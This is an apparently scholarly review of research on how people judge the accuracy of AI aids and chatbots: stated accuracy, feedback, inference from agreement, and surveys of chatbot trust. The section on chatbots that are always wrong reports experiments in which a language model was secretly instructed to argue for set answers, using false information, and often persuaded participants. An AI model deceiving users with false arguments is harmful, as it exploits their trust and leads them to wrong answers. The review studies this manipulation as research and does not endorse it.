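Confidence had the largest effect on people's beliefs but almost none on their behavior. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may have anchored their answers to the confidence score because both were numbers between 0 and 1. Someone who has just read "0.92" can type "0.85" without much thought. They also suggest that people may switch only when their belief passes some threshold, so a modest rise in belief would leave most decisions unchanged.

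The effects on belief were small in absolute terms. In the first half, among people whose model was right 55% of the time, reading "90%" instead of "60%" raised the average belief by 2.7 percentage points. High confidence scores raised it by 7.2 points. But in the warehouse, people's initial expectations matched the figure they had heard. They gave those expectations before seeing the automation work, when the figure was nearly all they had to go on. The speed-dating participants were judging particular predictions, with a profile, a confidence score and their own first answer in front of them.

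The benchmark only partly fits these results. The first-half scores differed by 40 points and the stated figures by 30, and the scores had about 1.7 times as much effect on belief. People would respond in that ratio if they gave the stated figure as much weight as about 16 cases, which is close to the weight implied by the earlier experiment. But at that weight, seeing 20 cases should have cut the stated figure's effect on belief by more than half, and the effect did not shrink. It was 0.26 in the first half, among the groups with the poor model, and 0.27 in the second half, across all groups. The screen repeated the stated accuracy with every prediction, which may have kept it in people's minds.

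Rechkemmer and Yin also help to explain why stated accuracy seemed to stop mattering after a poor record. As in the earlier experiment, a higher stated figure increased switching and self-reported trust only if the model had scored well. The pattern did not hold for beliefs about the model's accuracy. People who had read "90%" apparently still thought somewhat better of the poor model than people who had read "60%", but they were no more inclined to use it. Participants working alone were right 54% of the time in the first half, so they had almost nothing to gain from a 55% model. The speed-dating results are therefore poor evidence that people discard high claims more readily than low ones.

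### False labels on a detector of synthetic faces

People saw a score in the speed-dating experiments, but *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022) does not mention telling people which of the aid's verdicts were right. The study varied both the stated and the actual accuracy of the aid. Participants judged whether pictures of faces were photographs or computer-generated, first 18 alone and then 18 with an AI's verdict. One AI was a real detector that was right 60% of the time. The other was simulated, and the researchers generated its verdicts to be right 90% of the time. Some groups saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% above each picture, which was true for half of these groups and false for the other half. Each group had about 50 people.

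The table shows how often people agreed with the AI:

| AI's actual accuracy | No figure stated | Stated as 60% | Stated as 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55.8% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 62.8% | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Changing the label from 60% to 90% raised agreement by three or four points, whether or not the label was true. Changing the AI itself raised agreement by about six or seven points. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can recognise how well an AI performs and do not simply believe what they read about it.

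The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because a more accurate AI will agree with people more often even if they ignore it. People working alone were right about 56% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with the 60% detector on about 51% of faces and with the 90% detector on about 55%. So about four of the six or seven percentage points could have arisen without anyone noticing that one AI was better. The label's effect doesn't have this problem, because the AI's verdicts stayed the same, but the groups were so small that it could be due to chance.

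Neither kind of evidence persuaded people to rely on the AI very much. Those who were correctly told that it was 90% accurate got 65% of the faces right, though they would have got 90% right by copying it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar shortfall in a different task. People got 37% of answers right alone and 50% after seeing the answers of an AI that they had been told was about 76% accurate.

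### The description–experience gap in gambles

In studies of gambles, the description–experience gap mostly concerns rare outcomes. Suppose people can choose between $1 for certain and a 5% chance of $25. People who read these odds tend to choose as if the $25 were more likely than it is, while people who learn the odds only by trying the gamble repeatedly tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is.

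One reason is that people usually try each option only a few times. After ten tries, 60% of them will not have seen the $25 prize, and 32% will have seen it once. The average frequency across everyone is correct, but most people's own experience makes the prize look rarer than it is. A recency effect adds to this, because people give more weight to their latest outcomes, which seldom include a rare one.

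The same arithmetic applies to an aid that is right 95% of the time. After ten cases, 60% of users will have seen no error, and nothing in that record alone would lead them to expect one. If the analogy with gambles holds, people who only read "95% accurate" are likely to worry too much about errors, and most people who only watch the aid briefly are likely to worry too little. The effect should be weaker for worse aids, because only about 6% of people would see ten cases without an error from an aid that is right 75% of the time.

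### Feedback and description in phishing detection

Chen, Proctor and Li (2016), in *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context*, applied the distinction between description and experience to an automated aid. Participants used a detector to help them identify phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other private information. "Description" meant telling participants the detector's actual reliability, and "experience" meant giving them feedback on their choices. The study measured how trustworthy participants said the detector was, whether they complied with its warnings and how good their decisions were.

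In the two experiments that Chen and colleagues published in 2018, feedback brought people's trust closer to the detector's reliability, in both their ratings and their behaviour. Description raised only the trust ratings. People also performed considerably better with a more reliable detector, but how much it helped could depend on how difficult the emails were to classify.

An accuracy figure can raise people's trust in an aid without making that trust better calibrated. Someone who expected a detector to be right 80% of the time should trust it less after being told, truthfully, that it is right 60% of the time. If people rate an aid more highly whatever accuracy figure they see, the figure may work partly as a sign of quality, as a stated 50% seemed to do in Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews.

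Chen and colleagues see their result as extending the description–experience gap from rare events to common ones, but it is probably a different kind of gap between description and experience. In gambles, people who read the odds and people who learn them from experience err in opposite directions about a rare outcome, and small samples explain much of the difference. In the phishing task, feedback affected behaviour but description did not, and small samples do not explain that.

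### Where the comparison with gambles breaks down

Unlike a gambler, who can predict the next outcome only from the odds, someone using an automated aid can often judge the case themselves. Feedback on whether each email was phishing shows users how often the detector is right, how often they are right, and what phishing emails look like. A stated reliability of 90% tells them only the first. People who get feedback may therefore use the detector more sensibly even if they have no better idea of its reliability.

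The speed-dating experiments support this explanation. The feedback screen showed only two percentages, one of which was the user's own score on the same cases, but it changed how people used the model. The comparison itself may help people decide, and they may not need to see each outcome.

An aid's stated accuracy is also less certain than the stated odds in most studies of gambles, which are true. The accuracy figure comes from someone else's test on other cases, and may be out of date or exaggerated. It can therefore be sensible to give one's own record with the aid extra weight. Doing so would be a mistake with a lottery whose odds are known, because a person has nothing more to learn about those odds from ten tries.

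An aid's outcomes also have patterns that a gamble's do not. A user may discover that a phishing detector is excellent on fake bank messages but poor on fake invoices, and follow it only for the bank messages. They would then use the detector better than they could by relying on either the stated figure or its overall record, though someone who measured only how often they agreed with it might conclude that they distrusted it.

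A fair test of the gap would give two groups the same information. One group could watch the detector judge 20 emails and learn the answer each time. Each person in the other group could read a summary of one watcher's record, such as "right on 18 of 20 emails, with one false alarm and one miss". Both groups would then estimate the detector's accuracy on new emails and decide when to follow it. Any difference in their estimates would come from how they had received the information. Researchers could also ask both groups to classify some emails without the detector, to find out whether feedback also works by teaching people about the task.

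## Estimating reliability without knowing the right answers

The rules for learning from experience all require the user to find out whether the aid was right, but outside the laboratory many users never do. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not already know, so they cannot easily notice mistakes. Financial or dietary advice may take years to prove good or bad, and a failed job application may have little to do with the chatbot's suggestions. Some questions about history or personal relationships are never settled.

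The user's own decision can also hide the outcome. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never learns how the applicant would have done. People in these situations still form an opinion of the aid, and they can most easily observe how often it agrees with them.

### What agreement reveals

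Suppose someone decides whether emails are phishing and is right 70% of the time, while an aid is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to be wrong about the emails that the person gets wrong. Over 100 emails, the expected counts are these:

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 63 (agree) | 7 (disagree) |
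| Person wrong | 27 (disagree) | 3 (agree) |

The person and the aid agree on 66 of the 100 emails. A person who treated agreement as a sign that the aid was right would estimate its accuracy at 66%, which is 24 points below its true accuracy of 90%. The estimate would be too low mainly because the person would count the 27 emails on which the aid was right and they were wrong as the aid's errors.

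If the person's accuracy is *a* and the aid's is *b*, the expected agreement rate is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The next table shows how it varies:

| Aid's accuracy | Agreement if the person is right 60% of the time | 70% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 42% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 58% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 66% | 82% |

Agreement rises with the aid's accuracy, so it can show which of two aids is better. But judging by agreement makes good aids look worse than they are and bad aids look better, especially to people who are not very good at the task. This may be another reason people's estimates are pulled towards the middle. It may also help explain the low reliability estimates in the X-ray task by Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, where participants had no feedback.

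A person who knows their own accuracy can correct for this by running the calculation backwards:

aid's accuracy = (agreement rate − (1 − *a*)) ÷ (2*a* − 1)

For the emails, this gives (0.66 − 0.30) ÷ 0.40, or 90%. If the same person believed they were right 80% of the time, they would estimate the aid's reliability at 77%, and if they believed they were right 90% of the time, they would estimate it at 70%. Overconfident people will therefore underrate a good aid even if they do the arithmetic correctly.

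People who never see the right answers also have little evidence about their own accuracy, and may act on how expert they think they are instead. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines how people treat an AI that sometimes declines to answer, in a task without feedback. The effect of abstention on whether people accepted advice depended on how expert they thought they were, but there was no detectable dependence on how accurate they were. One of the two accuracy measures covered only two questions, so it was very unlikely to detect a dependence, but the other covered the whole first half of the task.

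Even with the right value for *a*, learning from agreement is slow. Dividing by 0.40 makes chance variation in the agreement rate two and a half times as large. The person sorting emails would need about 16 times as many cases to estimate the aid's accuracy as precisely as someone who saw the right answers.

### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

The correction also depends on the errors being independent. Without that assumption, a person who is right 70% of the time can infer very little from an agreement rate of 66%. The aid could be right as little as 36% of the time, if the person was right in every disagreement, or as much as 96%, if the aid was right whenever the person was wrong.

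Shared errors make agreement misleading in the opposite direction, because when the person and the aid make the same mistake, the aid appears to be right. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, programmed two advisers. Participants saw two boxes for a fraction of a second and judged which contained more dots. The researchers kept the task hard enough that participants were right about 71% of the time. One adviser was right on 80% of trials and agreed with the participant's first answer on about 63%. The other agreed with the participant's first answer on 80% of trials, whether it was right or wrong, and so was right on only about 63%. Someone who treated agreement as accuracy would estimate that the first adviser was right about 63% of the time and the second 80%.

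A very high agreement rate can be a warning sign. If errors are independent, even a perfect aid agrees with a person only as often as the person is right. Agreement of 80% is therefore too high for independent errors if the person is right 71% of the time, and the correction formula gives the aid an impossible accuracy of 121%. But a participant who believed they were right 90% of the time would get 87.5% from the formula and not notice a problem.

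### Learning about advisers without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, used the same kind of dot task to test whether people learn about advisers in this way. The advisers were simulated, but each appeared as a photograph of a person and gave spoken advice. Participants answered, heard one of four advisers, and answered again. Half of the 46 participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half had no feedback on individual trials.

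In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. The two advisers who were right 80% of the time should therefore have agreed with participants on about 63% of trials, and the two who were right 60% of the time on about 54%. Participants rated the more accurate advisers as more competent and moved further towards their advice. Neither effect differed significantly between people with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. Among those without feedback, the more accurate advisers had significantly more influence, but the difference in competence ratings fell just short of significance.

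A second experiment, with another 46 people, varied accuracy and agreement independently. Each adviser was right on either 80% or 60% of trials and agreed with the participant on either 80% or 60%. Without feedback, people gave higher competence ratings to the advisers who agreed with them more often, and accuracy made no detectable difference. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect, but people still gave somewhat higher ratings to those advisers, even when they were no more accurate.

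The researchers combined answers about accuracy, likeability, trustworthiness and influence into one score, so these ratings do not isolate perceived reliability. People may simply like advisers who agree with them, which could also explain why agreement still mattered to people who had feedback.

Jaquiery and Yeung avoided ratings by letting people choose which of two simulated advisers to hear from. Alongside the dot task, they asked about the dates of historical events, with or without feedback while people were getting to know the advisers. The table shows how often people chose the adviser named in the first column:

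| Adviser chosen | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeable over less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeable | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Participants could not have reliably told the two advisers apart by counting agreements, so the figure of 45% does not mean that they ignored useful evidence. They were right about only 59% of the dates, so the accurate adviser agreed with them on about 55% of questions and the inaccurate one on about 52%. They saw each adviser's advice on 15 questions before choosing, so on average the accurate adviser agreed with them on only about half a question more.

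The bottom row is harder to explain if people rely on agreement alone, because people without feedback should then have preferred the agreeable adviser. On average they had no preference, but individuals ranged from always choosing the accurate adviser to always choosing the agreeable one. Some may have been using a better guide than a simple count of agreements.

### Agreement on cases that people feel sure about

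People can estimate an aid's reliability better by giving more weight to agreement on cases where they feel sure of the answer. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. Suppose the person sorting emails feels sure about half of them and gets 85% of those right, but only 55% of the rest. An aid that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of email will agree with the person on 78% of the sure cases and 54% of the unsure ones. Counting agreement only on the sure cases reduces the person's underestimate of the aid's accuracy from 24 percentage points to 12.

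How well the method works depends on how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Lu and Yin tested it by having people and simulated models predict whether real speed daters wanted to meet again. They first ran a pilot study to find cases on which most people gave the same answer and felt confident. In the main experiment, 301 people made predictions for 20 of these cases, seeing a model's prediction after each of their own. The majority answer was wrong on six of the 20, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy.

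The model matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases, depending on the group, but its accuracy was always 70%. Nobody received feedback. People whose model agreed with them more often thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable. They then followed it more on ten harder cases, where all the models made identical predictions, even when those predictions were wrong.

These participants mistook shared errors for accuracy. A 70% accurate model with independent errors would have agreed with a person who was right 70% of the time on 58% of cases. The model that agreed most often matched its users' first answers on 90% of cases, because it made the same mistakes as most people. The model that agreed least often matched them on 45%, and was often right where its users were wrong. People trusted this model least, although it would have been the most useful to them.

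In a second experiment, with 466 people, the model was right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases, and people saw this score on a screen before the second phase. They then followed the model more if it had scored 80%, and its earlier agreement with them no longer had a significant effect on how much they followed it.

Among people whose model had scored 80%, those who had disagreed with it more often seemed slightly more willing to follow it, although the difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people concluded their own answers were poor. The agreement formula supports that reasoning, because it can also estimate a person's accuracy from the model's accuracy and how often the two agree. If a model is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, agreement of 50% implies that the person was right half the time, and agreement of 80% implies that the person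 was always right.

People's beliefs about themselves also mattered in a third experiment, in which Lu and Yin varied whether people felt sure when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed with it. Disagreeing with the model when they felt sure made people follow it less, but only if they had also felt sure in most of the cases where they agreed. People who had felt unsure when they agreed with the model gave lower estimates of both its accuracy and their own. How much people relied on the model roughly followed the gap between the two estimates. The evidence is weaker than in the earlier experiments because the researchers had to exclude a quarter of the participants to make the groups' agreement rates comparable.

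### Chatbots that are always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can tell good advice from bad when a chatbot argues for its answers. In each of four experiments, people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the last experiment), except in one condition with human advisers. The model had secret instructions to argue for a particular answer, using false information if necessary.

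The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record of being always right, right half the time or never right. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer in that final conversation:

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Final question | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
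| 1 | Yes | Participant unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Participant unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | Participant sure and correct | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | Participant sure and correct | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | Participant sure | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | Participant sure | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback followed a language model with a good record much more than one with a bad record, but the record made no significant difference for people without feedback. The gap between 48% and 38% among people without feedback in the third experiment was also not significant, with only about 50 people in each of these groups. People without feedback apparently failed to distinguish the models, and there is little reason to think they preferred the one that was always wrong.

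The first experiment, with 123 students, also shows how far people's reliance on an adviser can differ from their opinion of it. Students whose adviser was never right rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it. These are group figures, so the students who followed the adviser may have been the ones who rated it more highly. The students also gave their ratings after learning the answer to the final question.

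Participants had some reason to follow the adviser. The final question was the one they felt least sure about, either among those they had got right or among those they had got wrong. Their confidence averaged 21% on a scale where 0% meant a pure guess, which corresponds to about a 60% chance of being right. Jones and colleagues calculate that people this unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance. After four errors in four cases, a participant with a flat prior should estimate the adviser's reliability at 17%, a strong reason not to switch. But someone who had expected 80% accuracy, and gave that expectation the weight of 13 cases, would still estimate 61% after the four errors, just enough to justify switching. The adviser's arguments may also have seemed convincing on their own merits.

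In the third experiment, where participants were sure of a correct answer, the never-right adviser persuaded only 21% of those with feedback. This experiment randomly assigned feedback among 420 students, so it is better evidence for the effect of feedback than a comparison of the first two experiments, which took place at different times. A track record also mattered to participants who saw only a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed hints from the always-right source and 6% followed hints from the never-right one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

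People without feedback had unusually little information in these experiments. In the first four conversations, every adviser agreed with the participant's original answer exactly twice, and the participant had been confidently wrong about half of the questions. Counting agreements therefore could not separate good advisers from bad ones, even on questions where people felt sure. In ordinary use, a chatbot that was always wrong would soon contradict things the user knew. The results show that people can fail to detect a bad adviser when agreement is uninformative, but they probably understate how much people notice in ordinary use.

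The only clue participants had left was the quality of the adviser's arguments. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, 83% switched to the always-right adviser's answer and 53% to the never-right adviser's. They also rated the never-right adviser as making more errors. But on the final question they followed both advisers equally. They may have thought that even an adviser that made many errors was more likely to be right than they were, since their own answer was close to a guess.

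The fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers, who were other participants with no special knowledge. None of the 263 decision-makers knew in advance which kind of adviser they had, though 94% of those with the language model later identified it correctly. A better record significantly increased reliance on the model but not on the humans. The human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, and often defended correct answers with false claims, so the decision-makers may have had good reason to give them less credit for being right.

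Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting a language model and lose trust when they see it fail. In the fourth experiment, when people disagreed with the model in the first conversation, before it had any record, they switched to its answer 83% of the time. A good record may have helped as well. When the researchers compared conversations in which the model was right equally often, persuasion rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, although they had not planned this test.

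Participants had five short conversations in a single session, averaging just over a minute each in the first experiment. They earned nothing extra for right answers. People who use a chatbot hundreds of times have more chances to notice its errors and more to lose by missing them.

### Checking only some of the cases

Many users learn whether an aid was right only in some cases, and their own behaviour determines which ones. This selective feedback can produce a wrong estimate even if users apply the benchmark exactly to every outcome they see.

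Suppose a user who gets 75% of cases right alone tries an aid that is right 90% of the time. The user initially expects 80% accuracy, gives that expectation the weight of five cases, and permanently stops using the aid if the estimate falls below 75%. About 26% of such users will stop, most of them because of an error in the first two cases. They see no further results from the aid, so their estimates stay between 67% and 75%. The other users will eventually estimate about 90%, so the average across all users will be about 85%. A researcher would find that people underestimated the aid, even though no user gave an error too much weight.

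If the aid were right only 60% of the time, every user would eventually give up on it. They too would stop with an estimate between 67% and 75%, which is too high for this aid. People who have bad luck with a good aid can therefore end up with the same opinion as people who have ordinary experience with a poor one.

Other users keep the aid but check its answer only when it differs from their own. In the phishing example, the aid is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements. The user's estimate then depends on what they do with the cases they did not check:

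| Aid | Actual accuracy | Estimate from disagreements alone | Estimate if every agreement counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing aid with independent errors | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| Jaquiery and Yeung's agreeable adviser | 63% | 29% | 86% |

Counting agreements as successes works fairly well when errors are independent, because the person and the phishing aid are both wrong about only 3 emails in 100. It fails badly for the agreeable adviser, which shares most of the person's mistakes. Checking more disagreements would not help, because the shared mistakes all occur where the person and the adviser agree.

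A user who trusts an aid enough to stop checking it may not notice if it gets worse. If the aid was right in 95 of the first 100 cases and its accuracy then fell to 70%, the user would still estimate about 95%. Checking a random tenth of later cases would provide a fair but small sample. After 200 more cases, the user would have made 20 checks and found about six errors. Adding these checks to the first 100 cases would lower the estimate only to 91%. Checking only the answers that look suspicious would probably catch more errors for the same effort, but the error rate among those answers would be higher than the aid's overall error rate.

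## What people believe about chatbots and workplace aids

Checking a random sample of an aid's answers is a good way to estimate its reliability if later cases resemble earlier ones. Questions put to a chatbot often vary too much for this, because people ask about tax law, poetry and chest pain, and it may be excellent at one and poor at another. A user who has checked a dozen answers still has to guess how well it will handle kinds of question they have never seen it attempt. Railway signallers, pilots and doctors have a different problem, because they may work with one system for years without anyone measuring how often it is right.

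### From one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of people guessing a model's ability from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and estimated again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law and chemistry exams and puzzles designed to be hard for language models.

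For most random pairs of questions, people's second estimate was the same as their first. The exceptions were fairly predictable. A small language model trained on the responses predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would probably change people's expectations for a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom would not change their expectations for arithmetic. It also predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colour would have little effect on their expectations for chemistry, but that a wrong answer would have more.

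Overall, the predicted chance that a person would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference could arise even if people do not overweight errors, because a high estimate should rise less after a right answer than it falls after a wrong one, and people may not report small changes. An unchanged estimate therefore does not prove that a person thought the two questions were unrelated.

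A more capable model can be less accurate in use if people generalise wrongly about what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. A user who assumes the second model is good at all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, will get wrong answers a third of the time.

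Vafa and colleagues compared people's predicted beliefs with the answers of eight real models from around 2023. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the beliefs best matched the performance of GPT-4, the most capable model. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last with a score of 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored 0.392.

That reversal has limited practical importance. With such a heavy penalty, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted, on average, that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. Both scores imply that people gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of a right answer, so GPT-4's errors were only slightly harder to anticipate. The score also averages over errors instead of counting them, so a model that is wrong once in five questions can score the same as one that is wrong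 three times in five, although users of the first model would see far fewer mistakes.

People may also expect too much consistency from an AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. Participants never formed a full picture of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. These findings fit the many unchanged estimates in the larger study if people start with a fairly firm opinion of the AI as a whole that one answer can hardly change.

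### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI as they would judge a student. School tests assume that each student has a level of ability and each problem a level of difficulty, so success on a hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability. This reasoning works well for people, but different problems may be hard for an AI.

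The researchers took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured how many adults got each one wrong. They then gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which got 82% right. Its accuracy was almost unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Next, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants earned money for accurate estimates.

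| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's accuracy | about 80% | about 80% | 82% |
| People's estimate for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% | 80% |
| People's estimate for a random person | about 85% | about 30% | 64% |

People overestimated ChatGPT's accuracy by about ten percentage points on the easiest problems and underestimated it by about fifteen on the hardest. Because these errors cancelled out, a researcher who asked only about overall accuracy would have found people's beliefs almost perfectly calibrated. In 43% of their estimates, people gave ChatGPT a 100% chance of being right.

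Nobody had told participants that ChatGPT's mistakes were spread evenly across easy and hard problems, and they could sensibly guess that harder problems cause more of them. Their first estimates therefore show a wrong assumption more than bad reasoning. The same assumption affected how they interpreted new evidence. After seeing ChatGPT solve a different problem, they raised their estimate by about 13 points more if that problem was among the hardest than if it was among the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered their estimate by about five points more than a failure on a hard one, much as misses on easy targets did more damage in the laboratory.

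Someone who keeps this assumption has no reason to divide work between people and an AI by difficulty, because they would infer that an AI that does better on hard problems has more ability and is therefore also better at easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 people experience with an AI that violated the assumption. People answered 78% of "blue" problems and 23% of "green" problems correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each correctly. Participants chose between people and the AI 60 times, learning after each choice whether their pick had succeeded, and then chose who would do ten final problems of each colour.

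The best choice was to use people for the blue problems and the AI for the green ones, which would get 14.4 of the 20 problems right on average. Using the AI for everything would get 13.2. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers described the AI as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% made the best choice.

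Some of these mistakes were probably bad luck. About one in six participants who tried people and the AI 15 times each on blue problems would see the AI do better. This could explain most of the overuse in the black-box group, but not why overuse was more than twice as common when the AI seemed human. The experiment was small, though, and the difference was about eleven people.

Outside mathematics, people also judge an AI's mistakes by human standards. Dewey is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children on the website ParentData.org. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real failures, chosen in pairs that other parents had rated equally useless. One answer in each pair was a mistake a person might make, like explaining where to install a car seat when a parent asks which one to buy. The other was stranger, like answering the same question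 with information about baby food.

The stranger mistakes lowered people's opinion of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the less strange ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their different opinions could not both be accurate. Parents had rated most of its answers highly useful. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about 6 and 15 people, which is too few to say much about the effect on actual use.

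### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Users may do better if they can judge each answer when they see it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's judgements with the model's confidence, the probability it internally assigned to its answer. Participants read a question and the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

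The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice exams | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple-choice exams | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal confidence figures thus contained information that their explanations did not convey. People also overestimated how often the models' answers to the exam questions were right. But the researchers had picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and as a result the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone with a fair idea of how a model usually does on such exams would have overestimated it here, as people did with the hand-picked lie-detection advisers. The wide range of confidence also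 made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the models' internal figures.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. In a third condition, people saw no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although length is weak evidence of accuracy when the model can write a long explanation for any answer. They were no better at telling which answers were right, scoring 54% on the measure in the table with long explanations and 57% with none.

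Participants responded sensibly to expressions of doubt, so the researchers tested what would happen if a model said it was unsure only when its internal confidence was low. They kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Participants' estimates then became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Their own answers did not improve, probably because they had nothing better to replace the ones they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants rejected a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

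The same weakness appears in a more recent experiment with a chatbot called Theta, from *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Participants answered 67% of questions correctly when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, they were slightly more confident in their answers, asked fewer follow-up questions and spent about eight seconds less on each question, perhaps because the wrong answers matched their intuitions. These figures measure Theta's influence, but they don't distinguish people who believed it from people who doubted it but had no better idea.

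Most ChatGPT users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally recognise a wrong answer, especially on a familiar topic. One relied on whether the wording seemed "weird". They noticed errors mainly on very specific or technical questions, and some who had expected high accuracy became more cautious. But interviewees cannot report the errors they missed. If people catch mistakes mostly in subjects they know, they judge a chatbot in other subjects by generalising from those, and the earlier experiments found that people made errors when they generalised.

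The models in the studies by Vafa, Dreyfuss and Steyvers and their colleagues came out between 2022 and 2024, so their error rates are out of date. People's beliefs may have changed less than the models. If a newer model solved nearly all of the 414 school problems and people's estimates stayed the same, they would no longer overrate it on the easy problems but underrate it on all of them, by about ten points on the easiest and 35 on the hardest. But people who have used chatbots for years may have stopped expecting them to fail where a student would. The 2026 experiments by Jones and by Biswas and their colleagues used newer models or new analyses, but they tested how people respond to a track record, not whether people still assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI.

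### What surveys can and cannot match

Surveys reach many more people, but their questions are vaguer. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and 49% said they used chatbots. Among those who did not, 45% (about 23% of all adults) said a major reason was that they did not trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% called it a minor reason. Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal information (54%) were more common major reasons. Pew did not ask how often respondents thought chatbots were wrong.

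Pew Research Center (2026) reported in April that 22% of Americans get health information from chatbots at least sometimes. Healthcare Dive reports that only 18% of these users rated the information as very or extremely accurate, compared with 65% for information from health care providers. Pew notes that sizeable shares still found chatbots highly convenient and easy to understand. In a separate analysis of people who use chatbots for health, Pew found that 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% called it somewhat helpful.

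None of these results can be compared with a measured error rate. "Very accurate" has no fixed meaning, and someone who thinks a chatbot is right 90% of the time might reasonably not call it very accurate when the subject is medication. Respondents also had different chatbots and different questions in mind, and nobody checked the advice they had received. A chatbot's score on a medical exam would be a poor substitute for checking that advice, because patients' questions are often vague and leave out important symptoms.

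Asking current users also leaves out people who gave up on chatbots after bad answers, which probably makes the ratings more favourable. Many users may not know whether the answers they got were right. Half of Americans say it is at least somewhat difficult to tell whether the health information they come across is accurate.

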